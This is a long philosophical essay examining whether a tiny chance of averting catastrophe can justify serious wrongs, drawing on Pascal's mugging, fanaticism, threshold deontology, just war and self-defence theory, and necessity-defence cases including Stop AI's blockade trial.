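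A chance of one in 100,000 can be large enough to act on. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for secular solstice gatherings, puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million and still recommends a seatbelt. But wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort and wrongs nobody. The reader's arithmetic would also justify killing 50,000 people for one chance in 100,000 of saving all eight billion, because that chance is worth 80,000 lives on average, even though the killing would almost certainly achieve nothing.

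Killing those 50,000 people can't be excused on the grounds that they would soon have died with everybody else. That reasoning would excuse almost any killing. The prediction of disaster may also be wrong, in which case the victims lose the rest of their lives.

### Pascal's mugging

The reader's argument resembles fanaticism but is more moderate. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any guaranteed finite good, however large, some finite good is great enough that the tiny chance of it is better than the guarantee. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how good things can get has to agree, because a probability *ε* of a prize worth more than *v*/*ε* has a higher expected value than a guaranteed good worth *v*.

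*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how this could go wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its value, 100 livres, tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the man will pay, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the value, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly answers that the man is much less likely to pay the larger sum.

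The mugger then says he has magical powers and can provide any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and would keep any promise he made at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it, so the expected return is 100 happy days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

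Pascal first recognized that larger promises are less believable, but then made the mistake of assigning a single probability to every promise the mugger might make. If a promise a thousand times as large were always at least a thousand times less likely to come true, raising the offer would never help the mugger. But it is hard to show that the probability must always fall that fast, and a person who isn't certain that it does may still be open to the mugger's offer.

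The mugger in the story doesn't have to be a magician. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour (2021) sets a version in a pub, where the mugger wants a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. The mugger could just as easily ask for a forged report. Someone who accepted any tiny chance of a large enough benefit as an excuse would commit almost any wrong for anyone who could describe a large enough catastrophe.

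One defence is that refusing the mugger might also bring an equally unlikely and enormous reward, so the two possibilities cancel. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if they always cancelled exactly. He argues that fanatics would in practice have to spend their lives looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value. This is a problem for the reader with the 1e-5 argument, because the survival of 8 billion people is a finite good, and a consistent fanatic would abandon it for a far smaller chance of an infinite one.

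Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging in 2007, rejects this kind of reasoning about humanity's survival. In a passage that a commenter on the 2022 essay quoted, he wrote that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be something else with a larger chance to worry about instead. He was objecting to projects whose entire route to success is wildly improbable and whose supporters use the size of the prize to end the discussion. He was not objecting to small contributions, since a thousand people who each add 0.001 percentage points to a project's chance of success together add one percentage point.

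An honest engineer who checks one more gauge may raise the dam's chance of success by only 1 in 100,000, but her work adds to everyone else's. Forgeries don't add up this way, because discovering one can ruin the rest.

### A chain of small trades

Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism sounds absurd but thinks that rejecting it is worse. One of his arguments, from Nick Beckstead, begins with the certainty of saving one life. Exchanging that for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives looks like an excellent trade. The next trade multiplies the chance by a fraction such as 0.9999999 and vastly increases the number of lives, and it looks excellent too.

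In Wilkinson's version, each trade multiplies the chance by 0.999999. After about 11.5 million trades, the chance of saving anyone has fallen below one in 100,000, and more trades would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

To avoid this conclusion, a person can say that at some point, as the chance of success falls, no increase in the number of lives makes up for even a minute further drop. Wilkinson concedes that this may seem easy to accept. He puts more weight on his other arguments, including one about ancient Egypt. Someone might avoid fanaticism by holding that the total value of all the good lives in history can approach a limit but never exceed it. How much it matters to save the valley then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so the engineer might have to ask an archaeologist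 how well the Egyptians lived before deciding what to do about the dam. Wilkinson defends this argument against recent objections in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument that is easy to adapt to the valley. One device is certain to save exactly one of the thousand people, chosen at random. Another has one chance in a thousand of saving them all, and would leave each survivor slightly better off than the first would. Each person is equally likely to survive with either device and would have a slightly better life if saved by the second, so everyone should prefer the second. With a billion people instead of a thousand, the same reasoning implies that everyone should prefer one chance in a billion of saving them all to the certain rescue of one.

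This is a good reason to take small chances seriously when everyone affected is in the same position. It gives much less support to a wrongful long shot, because that usually makes a victim's prospects worse. If the forgery might send an innocent inspector to prison, the gamble can't be justified to him as better for each person separately.

### Ignoring tiny chances

Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should ignore outcomes whose probabilities are small enough. As Wilkinson explains it, Monton starts from a standard defence of expected value: someone who makes the same bet often enough will get an average result close to the expected one. But people don't live long enough for very unlikely bets to average out. Someone who pays a mugger every night for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a reward will almost certainly die poorer.

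Wilkinson thinks this has some force when people gamble with their own lives. But many people make moral decisions, and their results add up. If 100,000 people each take a separate gamble with one chance in 100,000 of doing enormous good, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. This helps the fanatic less when the gambles are wrongs, because the harms add up too. If each gamble required killing somebody, 100,000 people would be killed.

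The feeling that tiny chances don't matter is unreliable. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. In another study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

A rule for ignoring small chances also needs a cut-off, and any particular number looks arbitrary. The gain of 1e-5 counts for nothing if the cut-off is one in 10,000, but for 80,000 lives if it is one in a million. The answer can also depend on how finely a person divides the possibilities. The engineer could split her rare fault into thousands of exact crack patterns, each below the cut-off, and conclude that the device was worthless, though nothing about the dam had changed.

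Small risks add up as well. If 100,000 factories each ignored an independent one in 100,000 risk of an explosion that would destroy a city, at least one city would probably be lost. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise rules for ignoring tiny probabilities either still lead to fanatical verdicts in some cases or lead people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't solve the problem.

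Speyer points out that people who dismiss tiny chances have to do so consistently. If humanity's odds of survival really were microscopic, the possibility of a wonderful future would be as weak a reason to do honest safety work as it is to pay a mugger. Speyer doubts the odds are that low once people allow for everything they don't know.

### The costs of every option

There are only three ways to respond to the chain of trades, and Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that all three are unpalatable. On a reckless theory, every trade is worth making, so a person should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not worth making, so a person may turn down an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, A can be better than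 B and B better than C without A being better than C.

In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Francis gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It is timid to sit at home without toilet paper to avoid the risk of a car accident on the way to the shops. It is reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark called Killer Clive for a party to celebrate winning the lottery tomorrow.

Timidity has strange implications when the stakes are high, even though it sounds prudent. Suppose the value of saving lives can never exceed 100 points, and saving 8 billion people is already worth 99.5. A 99% chance of saving any larger number is worth at most 99 points. Saving 8 billion people for certain would therefore be better than a 99% chance of saving a trillion times as many.

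Someone could also decline to choose. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory stops working when values are huge. Schwitzgebel argues that people managed without it for most of history, and that it isn't irrational to set it aside when it leads to paradox.

That reply doesn't establish where expected-value reasoning becomes unreliable. Engineers and insurers use expected values every day for probabilities of one in 100,000 or smaller, so the reader's sum can't be dismissed just because the probability is small. The paradoxes do weaken the claim that anyone is obliged by arithmetic to do something terrible. If a calculation is the only argument for an atrocity, enormous stakes are a poor reason to trust it, because the method gives absurd answers when the stakes are that large.

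### Whether the gain is a gain

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more practical objection, saying that most people are wrong about whether they are adding 1e-5 and even tend to get the sign wrong.

Suppose the act has a 1e-5 chance of saving humanity and a 1.1e-5 chance of ruining a rescue that would otherwise have worked. With 8 billion people alive, the expected gain is 80,000 lives and the expected loss is 88,000, a net loss of 8,000. The two probabilities differ by one in a million, and nobody can estimate the effects of sabotage or propaganda on humanity's survival that precisely.

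A small risk of ruining a rescue is also enough to cause a loss of 1.1e-5. If humanity has a 1% chance of a rescue, an act causes that loss if it has just over one chance in a thousand of ruining the rescue. If the chance of a rescue is 10%, one chance in 9,000 is enough. A scandal that discredited everyone working on the problem could easily cause a larger loss.

Experience couldn't settle the matter either. If history could be rerun many times, with humanity surviving in 10% of runs, it would take more than seven billion runs with the act, and as many without it, to clearly distinguish a difference of 1e-5 in the survival rate from chance.

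Uncertainty about whether an act helps or hurts doesn't by itself make the act bad. Someone who is 60% sure that it adds 1e-5 to the chance of success, and otherwise thinks it subtracts the same amount, should still expect it to save 16,000 lives. The objection works only if there is some reason to expect more harm than good. One such reason is that people tend to overestimate how much good their own wrongdoing will do.

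### Absolute prohibitions

People who believe in moral constraints think that even a real benefit may not justify a serious wrong. Absolutists hold that some constraints may never be broken, however likely the benefit. If forging data is always wrong, it is wrong whether the device is certain to save a thousand people or has only a 2% chance of saving them.

Absolutism faces a problem when it is unclear whether an act would break the rule. Suppose the engineer wants to jam the sluice gate open at night, but doing so could kill an innocent person who might be camping by the river below. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers an absolutist could give her and objects to all of them.

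If an absolute rule forbids any risk of breaking it, people can do almost nothing. For example, Immanuel Kant thought breaking a promise was always wrong, but any act might break a promise the person has forgotten. If the rule applies only when an act is certain to break it, it will hardly ever apply, because hardly anything is certain. A probability threshold between these extremes avoids both results but has other problems.

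Huemer uses criminal trials to illustrate the difficulty. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, but no court can be certain of guilt. If judges convicted 10,000 people, each with 99% certainty, they would punish about 100 innocent people, and anyone who set up the system would know this in advance. An absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent therefore seems to rule out having criminal courts.

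Some philosophers have tried to express absolute rules in numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many people survive, and killing an innocent person is worth minus 1,000. An act certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, but a risk of up to 10% is acceptable if enough lives depend on it. These figures assume that the rescue will work, and a long shot justifies much less risk. If the rescue has only a 2% chance of working, it is worth at most 2 points, and the acceptable risk of killing someone falls to 0.2%.

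None of this helps justify the engineer's forgery. She may not know what the fault is or whether the device will work, but she knows she is making up the readings, so puzzles about uncertain violations do little to weaken the case for a ban on deliberate lying.

### One life for a 1% chance of saving ten thousand

Threshold deontologists permit breaking a moral constraint when enough is at stake. Suppose one of them thinks it permissible to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to save 1,000 others, but not to save fewer. Is the killing also permissible if it has only a 1% chance of saving 10,000?

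Whether the killing is allowed depends on how we apply the threshold. We could count the expected number of lives saved, which is 100 here, so the killing would be forbidden. We could instead count the lives saved if the act works, which is 10,000, so it would be allowed. A third option is to use that second count but also require a minimum chance of success, such as 10%.

| Chance of success | Lives saved if it works | Expected lives saved | Allowed by expected lives? | Allowed by lives if it works? | Allowed with a 10% minimum? |
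|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 1,500 | 900 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.001% | 8 billion | 80,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

The least defensible rule counts the lives an act would save if it worked and ignores how likely it is to work. It would allow someone to kill for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 1,000 people, and any killer could satisfy it with a theory of how the killing might save enough lives.

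Counting expected lives makes sense to someone who considers many cases together. If a hundred officials in separate emergencies each killed one person for a 1% chance of saving 10,000, they would kill a hundred people and, on average, save 10,000. That is only a hundred lives saved per killing, a tenth of the threshold. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* defends expected value in general on similar grounds, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people, thinking about a long series of decisions, would want the option with the highest expected value to be chosen every time.

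But this rule brings back fanaticism. The 1e-5 gain in the chance of saving 8 billion people passes because it is worth 80,000 expected lives, eighty times the threshold. A one-in-a-trillion chance of securing the lives of ten quadrillion future people would also pass, at 10,000 expected lives. A believer in constraints who adopted the rule would firmly object to killing one person to save 999, but not to killing one person because of speculation about the distant future.

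A minimum chance of success rules out both of those cases. It could also be combined with the count of expected lives, so that a killing had to pass both tests. The engineer's forgery would fail a 10% minimum, because there is only a 2% chance that the fault is of the kind for which the device works. But a lie is less serious than a killing, so a lower minimum might be appropriate. Nobody has a good way to choose the minimum, but the same was true of the figure of 1,000 lives.

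### Two skiers

Probability cut-offs have a deeper problem than arbitrariness. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates it with two skiers on separate slopes, each about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Suppose it is right to shoot a skier who is trying to kill others, but always wrong to shoot one who doesn't know of the danger. The person with the rifle can't tell which kind each skier is.

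Suppose that shooting a skier is permissible if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and that each of two skiers has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

Judging each shot as a separate act that needs to pass only its own test leads to a result that is hard to believe. If a very good marksman in Smith and Jackson's story could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single act would carry the 15% risk. Killing both men would then be wrong with one bullet but permissible with two.

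A rule that requires a minimum chance of success has the same fault in reverse. Suppose two plans could each save 10,000 people, each requires killing one innocent person, and each has an independent 6% chance of working. A 10% minimum forbids either plan alone, but it permits carrying out both and killing two people, because the chance that at least one works is about 11.6%. Huemer describes a harmless example of the same pattern, in which a donor should not support either of two struggling artists alone but should support both, because the chance that at least one produces a masterpiece is then high enough.

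In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson by proposing to apply the cut-off to each person's risk of being wronged, not to the total risk of wronging somebody. Each skier faces an 8% risk of being shot though innocent, which is under the 10% cut-off, so on their view the marksman may shoot both, however many bullets it takes. This fits the idea that a constraint protects individuals, on which the marksman owes something to each skier but nothing extra to the pair.

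Huemer objects that this rule could make it better to endanger many people than one. It would allow exposing a hundred innocent people to an 8% risk of death each, which would kill eight on average, but forbid exposing one person to a 12% risk. The rule also doesn't settle whether an engineer who plans several acts, each with an 8% risk of ruining the same innocent inspector, should judge them one by one or together.

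Sergio Tenenbaum (2017) is sceptical of multiplying the seriousness of a wrong by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains one reason for such scepticism. A deontologist can say that someone who recklessly endangers a neighbour wrongs her even if by luck she is unharmed, because the reckless person treated her safety as unimportant. Expected value theory, by contrast, gives an outcome in which nobody is hurt the same value whether or not there was ever a danger. On the deontologist's view, a risky act is its own kind of act rather than a mixture of a harmful act and a harmless one, and whether it is right or wrong depends partly on what the agent believed.

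Someone who accepts this can ask what the marksman knows and whether shooting on that evidence treats each skier with proper respect, without first adding up the chances that the skiers are innocent. But this approach doesn't provide a formula for the answer, so the marksman still has to decide whether 8% is too much.

Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This helps explain why driving a friend to the airport seems so different from a desperate scheme. Pedestrians run some risk from other people's cars, but most of them benefit from living in a society with roads. An innocent inspector who goes to prison because of a forged report is harmed by a gamble that someone else chose in secret, and he is not part of any such system.

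### Dirty hands

In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that an act can be both permissible and wrong. In his view, a political leader may do what he ought to do, all things considered, and still be guilty of a moral wrong.

In Walzer's best-known example, the police have captured a rebel who knows, or probably knows, where his side has hidden bombs that will go off within a day in apartment buildings around the capital. The country's new leader believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it because he thinks he must try to save the people who may otherwise die. Walzer thinks a good man in that office might have to give the order, and that he should feel guilty afterwards. A leader who felt no guilt would be worse, and so perhaps would one who refused to give the order, and let the bombs go off, to keep his conscience clean.

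Utilitarians find Walzer's view confused. They say that if the order was right, the guilt is at most a useful habit that makes leaders slow to do such things again. Absolutists think the leader should have refused. Walzer's view has the advantage of fitting the way many decent people think about such cases, including those who believe they would give the order.

In Michael Walzer's "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands", a leader must decide whether to order the torture of a prisoner who "probably knows" where bombs are hidden, but Walzer does not say how probable this has to be. If such prisoners are 90% likely to know, most leaders who give the order will have some benefit to weigh against the wrong they did. If they are 1% likely to know, ninety-nine leaders in a hundred will have tortured someone who had nothing to tell them. The wrong is just as bad in both cases, but the chance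 of a benefit is much smaller in the second. So even people who accept that political leaders must sometimes do wrong can reasonably demand a good chance of success.

Walzer also cared about what happens to wrongdoers afterwards. The state punishes people who break the law for moral reasons in acts of civil disobedience, but leaders who break moral rules for reasons of state usually escape punishment. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who accept execution as punishment for killing. The engineer could resolve to confess once the dam is safe. That would show that she took the wrong seriously, but it would not make her device more likely to work or give the inspector back his years in prison.

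### "The price point of failure"

Yudkowsky states his position on the moral question in a single line of the 2022 essay: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." This could be a moral principle about when a person may break a constraint, or a prediction that breaking one will not work.

Much of the surrounding text reads like a forecast. He expects to end up "playing nice" because no other option will be worth taking, and he tells readers not to treat this as a promise. Someone who believed in an absolute constraint would have no reason to add that warning, and would not concede, as he does, that an act that really saved the world might be worth discussing.

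If it is only a forecast of failure, it doesn't rebut the 1e-5 argument, because the reader who makes that argument already expected the act to fail. It also gives the engineer no reason not to forge in her desperate case, if her figures are right and the forgery nearly doubles the dam's chance.

The talk of a price suggests something stronger. People who sell something expect to receive the money, and will not usually accept a lottery ticket instead, even one with the same expected value. On this reading, Yudkowsky might consider giving up his ethics in exchange for a saved world, but not for a small chance of one. That principle forbids the engineer's forgery, which would leave the dam about 98% likely to fail, and it forbids the reader's act even if the 80,000 expected lives are real.

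The principle is also a form of threshold deontology, with a minimum chance of success as the threshold, and shares its weaknesses. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the minimum. He writes of acts that would "really actually save the world", which suggests near certainty, but a surgeon who operates with a 60% chance of success is not giving anything up in return for failure. The principle would also seem to permit several wrongs together while forbidding each one individually, if each was too unlikely to help alone but the combination was likely enough to.

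The text supports the forecast better than the principle, and so does his 2008 case for ethical injunctions, which rests on how badly people judge such acts. But only the principle could restrain someone who has correctly calculated that the act offers a small gain. It doesn't depend on pessimism about AI or distrust of human reasoning, and others reached it long before him. Theories of just war and self-defence have versions of it that require anyone who means to do serious harm for a good end to have a reasonable chance of achieving that end.

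## The requirement of a reasonable chance of success in war, self-defence and law

Most just war theorists, who study when war is morally permissible, hold that a government may not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, even if its cause is just and every peaceful alternative has failed. War kills conscripts on both sides and civilians who had no say in it. Victory might justify some of those deaths, but a government that cannot win kills people to no purpose.

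Theorists have long disagreed about how good the chance of success must be. In the sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan wanted a ruler to be morally certain of victory before declaring war. The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez rejected this in a work published in 1621, because such certainty is almost never available, waiting for it may harm the state, and requiring it would prevent a weak ruler from ever declaring war on a strong one. Suárez thought a ruler who was more likely to lose than to win should nearly always avoid an offensive war, but should still fight a defensive one because it is a necessity rather than a choice.

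Without an exception like Suárez's, the condition favours the strong, because an aggressor could take away a small country's right to resist by attacking with a large enough force. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, it had more than forty times as many people. The Finns fought for three and a half months and had to give up about a tenth of their territory, but they stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet demands without a war, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

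Finland's chance of success depended on what counted as success. It had almost no chance of defeating the Red Army, but a much better one of inflicting enough losses that conquest would not be worth finishing. The United States Catholic bishops loosened the condition further in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*. They accepted it as a guard against hopeless resistance, but added that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be a "proportionate" witness. This exception is humane, but it makes the condition easy to evade, because any government can say it is defending key values.

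The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2005) treated the requirement of a reasonable chance of success as part of the broader condition of proportionality, under which a war's harms must not be excessive compared with its benefits. Suppose that a country's independence would justify up to 50,000 innocent deaths, and that a war to defend it would cause 10,000. If victory were certain, the war would be proportionate. With a 10% chance of victory, the expected benefit would justify only 5,000 deaths, so the country should not fight unless its chance were at least 20%. If the war would cause only 500 innocent deaths, a 1% chance would be enough.

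On this reading, the chance of success a government needs depends on how much harm it will do, and there is no fixed minimum. That explains why a nearly hopeless strike or boycott seems much easier to defend than a nearly hopeless war. It also means that large enough stakes could justify a war with almost no chance of success. Threshold deontologists face the same difficulty when they count expected lives. Anyone who wants to rule out such wars has to keep a separate minimum chance of success.

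### Resistance that cannot succeed

The same condition seems to apply to self-defence, because a person may use only the force necessary to stop an attack, and force that can't stop the attack isn't necessary for stopping it. In *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Statman showed that this leads to a puzzle, since attackers would gain more protection as their victim's chance of stopping them fell. A woman who can't prevent a group of men from raping her, but could injure one of them, would apparently have to submit without hurting anybody.

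The Warsaw Ghetto uprising is the best-known historical case. In the summer of 1942 the Germans deported about 265,000 Jews from the ghetto to the Treblinka death camp. When German forces came to deport the remaining Jews on 19 April 1943, several hundred fighters with pistols, grenades and home-made bombs resisted them for nearly a month. The fighters did not expect to save the ghetto, and few expected to live. Hardly anyone believes they wronged the soldiers they shot.

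Statman keeps the success condition and argues that the fighters met it, because they were defending their honour as well as their lives. People who set out to murder others also treat them as worthless. Victims who fight back reject that treatment, and they can succeed in defending their honour even if they all die.

Statman's appeal to honour faces two objections. The first is that a man may not shoot someone who has only insulted him, so honour by itself doesn't seem to justify killing. Statman's defenders can reply that murder is a much graver affront than an insult, and that a murderer has little ground to complain about being shot for it. The second objection, which is harder to answer, concerns a victim who could safely run away but would be humiliated by doing so. Statman's view seems to entitle him to stay and kill his attacker for the sake of his honour, even though he could save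 his life without hurting anyone.

Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), also gives honour a role. She holds that attackers are liable only to harm that is a proportionate means of averting a threat. If force can't save the victim's life, the attacker is therefore liable to it only if it averts some other threat, which can be the threat to honour. Joseph Bowen (2016) objected that if victims use force to affirm their own worth, someone has to show that hurting the attacker does this better than a harmless act of defiance would.

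Other philosophers doubt that a lone victim needs a prospect of success. Suzanne Uniacke (2014) questioned whether the condition carries over from war to individual self-defence, and Uwe Steinhoff has rejected a separate success condition for self-defence. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because a head of government who starts a hopeless war gets conscripts and civilians killed, whereas a woman who fights back against an attacker mostly risks worse injury to herself, which is her decision to make.

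The attacker's guilt also matters. If he has lost much of his claim not to be harmed, a much smaller benefit can justify harming him, and a 1% chance of survival may be enough. Some of the ghetto fighters did escape through the sewers. This explains why most desperate resistance is justified without any theory of honour. Statman's answer may still be needed for a victim who knows for certain that nothing will help, but real victims rarely know that.

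### Bystanders and allies

All of these arguments concern harm to attackers. Suppose that a ghetto fighter could hit a soldier only by throwing a grenade into a room where a family was hiding, and that this would save nobody. His honour would not justify throwing it, because the family had not violated his honour and their lives matter more than his chance to assert it. If the grenade had a good chance of saving a hundred people, some philosophers would permit throwing it and others would not, but almost none would permit it without that chance.

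The difference between enemies and allies also applies to deception. A fighter could tell a soldier at the gate any lie, however unlikely it was to work. But if he falsely told his own comrades that help was coming, so that they would stay and fight instead of trying to escape through the sewers, he would be taking away the last important decision of people who had not attacked anyone.

The laws of war forbid some lies. The Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol on international conflicts permits decoys and false information, but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing people by "perfidy", such as pretending to surrender and then opening fire. A commander can't escape this ban by showing that the trick would work. If soldiers regularly faked surrender, the other side would stop accepting real surrenders, so the ban protects a form of trust that both armies need.

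The dam's owner, who is still helping the team, is much more like a comrade than a soldier at the gate. The inspector, who might go to prison over the forgery, is a bystander. The leniency that most people show towards hopeless self-defence therefore doesn't help justify the engineer's treatment of either of them.

### The necessity defence

In criminal law, a defendant who broke the law to prevent something worse can sometimes plead necessity, which American lawyers also call "choice of evils". If the defence succeeds, the court treats the act as justified and acquits.

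The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, contains an influential version of the necessity defence. The defence justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid harm to themselves or someone else, as long as that harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. It is unavailable if legislators have already ruled it out for that situation. In an example from the Code's commentary, a man breaches a dike because this is the only way to save a whole town, though he knows that the water will flood a farm. If prosecutors charge him with killing the people in the farmhouse, he can answer that he saved more innocent lives than he took.

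Some courts would reject that answer. In 1884, English judges held that necessity was no defence to murder and convicted Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive.

The man at the dike is sure his plan will work. The Code doesn't set a minimum chance of success or even require that the danger be imminent, and it relies mainly on what the defendant believed. But an engineer who thinks her forgery is 98% likely to make no useful difference can hardly say she believed it was necessary to avoid the flood. At most, she believed it was necessary for a small chance of avoiding it.

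American federal courts have spelled out stricter conditions. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), an appeals court in the western United States listed four. The defendants must have:

- chosen the lesser evil;
- acted to prevent imminent harm;
- reasonably expected their conduct to be a direct cause of averting that harm;
- had no legal alternative.

In 1989, the defendants entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, with about thirty protesters, splashed fake blood on the walls and counters, and refused to leave. They wanted to stop American tax money from going to El Salvador, where the government was fighting a civil war. The court held that necessity could never excuse "indirect" civil disobedience, meaning the breaking of a law that is not itself the target of the protest. It reasoned that the existence of a government policy did not count as a harm under the defence, and that closing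 a tax office could not end the policy because Congress would still have to change its mind. The court also held that protesters always had a legal alternative, because they could petition Congress.

The court's point about Congress resembles Yudkowsky's question to the reader who wanted to gain time by drastic measures. Even if the protest got attention, other people would still have to respond in the right way. The third argument is less convincing, because although protesters can always write to Congress, a letter with no prospect of working is not much of an alternative. If a court requires the crime to have a real chance of success, it should apply the same test to the lawful option.

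Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but doubted that the defence rested on utilitarian reasoning alone. He thought it might also depend on basic ideas of right and proper conduct. If he was right, a defendant could show that a crime would do more good than harm and still lose.

None of these conditions sets a minimum probability of success, and the chance of success matters less when a long shot does less harm. Few people would want a court to convict a man who broke into a locked boathouse for a rope to throw to a drowning child because the rope was likely to fall short. The danger was immediate, he had nothing better to try, and a bad throw would not make the child's position worse.

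### Protesters in court

Some judges have let climate activists use the necessity defence. In October 2016, Ken Ward cut his way into a pipeline site in Washington State and closed a valve, temporarily stopping the flow of oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge would not let him argue necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because the judge had violated his right to present a defence.

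Under Washington's version of the rule, Ward had to show that he reasonably believed the crime was necessary "to avoid or minimize" a harm. He offered evidence about climate change, the effects of civil disobedience, and his decades of lawful campaigning, which he thought had failed. The court did not rule that he was right, but held that a jury should decide whether his belief was reasonable and whether any real alternative remained.

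Because of the word "minimize", Ward did not need to show that closing one valve would prevent climate change. Stopping some oil for a few hours might count as a tiny but direct reduction in harm, although other supplies could replace that oil. Inspiring people to change energy policy would be a long shot at a much larger reduction. The engineer can make only the long-shot argument, because a device for the rare fault would do nothing against the other faults.

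California courts have recently been stricter. In 2018 and 2019, members of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere entered two poultry farms and removed birds they believed were suffering. According to The Intercept (2023), the group had long argued that if people may break into a car to save a suffocating dog, they should also be allowed to rescue farm animals. The trial judge did not let the group's co-founder, Wayne Hsiung, put this defence to the jury, which convicted him in 2023.

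On 30 April 2026 a California appeals court agreed with the judge about necessity. According to Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the court held that the defence requires an emergency, a threat of physical harm and no lawful alternative. The activists had prepared far in advance by consulting lawyers, asking a vet to assess earlier footage, and training teams to enter the barns in biohazard suits. Both incidents also took place during or just before a large animal rights event. The court thought this undermined any claim that Hsiung had acted in an emergency. California law also let private citizens complain about animal cruelty and obtain official action, and there was no evidence that Hsiung had done so.

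The emphasis on planning is hard to reconcile with the demand for a reasonable chance of success. People who check their facts and practise are more likely to achieve their aim, but their preparations also make it look as if they had time to act legally. Often they did have time, and the court's second reason was the better one. But a harm can be serious, long-lasting and beyond any lawful remedy, and then one would hope that a person who intended to break the law would plan carefully.

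The court reversed two of Hsiung's convictions, for conspiracy and for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. A law professor and a former prosecutor had told him that his plan was lawful, and the jury should have been allowed to consider whether he sincerely believed them. Simpson explains that such a mistaken belief can show that a defendant lacked the specific intent these crimes require. It doesn't justify the act, and Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave private property stood.

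Whether jurors hear a defendant's reasons can affect the verdict. Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025) compares the trials of two American protesters. Zoe Rosenberg took chickens from a California slaughterhouse. The judge barred the necessity defence and evidence about conditions there, and the jury convicted her. A jury in Washington, D.C., acquitted Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a border agent. Those jurors surely knew he was protesting. Such an acquittal shows that a jury sympathised with a defendant, but not that the act had any chance of working.

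#### The Stop AI blockade

Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on developing advanced AI, had hoped to use the necessity defence since its first blockades of OpenAI's offices in 2024. In a notice for an earlier trial date, it argued that its members' actions were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". This argument addresses whether the harm is great enough, but not whether a blockade would prevent it.

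Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025 she and other protesters sat in front of OpenAI's doors after one of them locked a chain through the handles. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer would argue necessity. The lawyer had also tried to make Sam Altman testify, presumably about the dangers of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena.

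The jury heard evidence from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the technology. But it found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and she had to serve seven of them.

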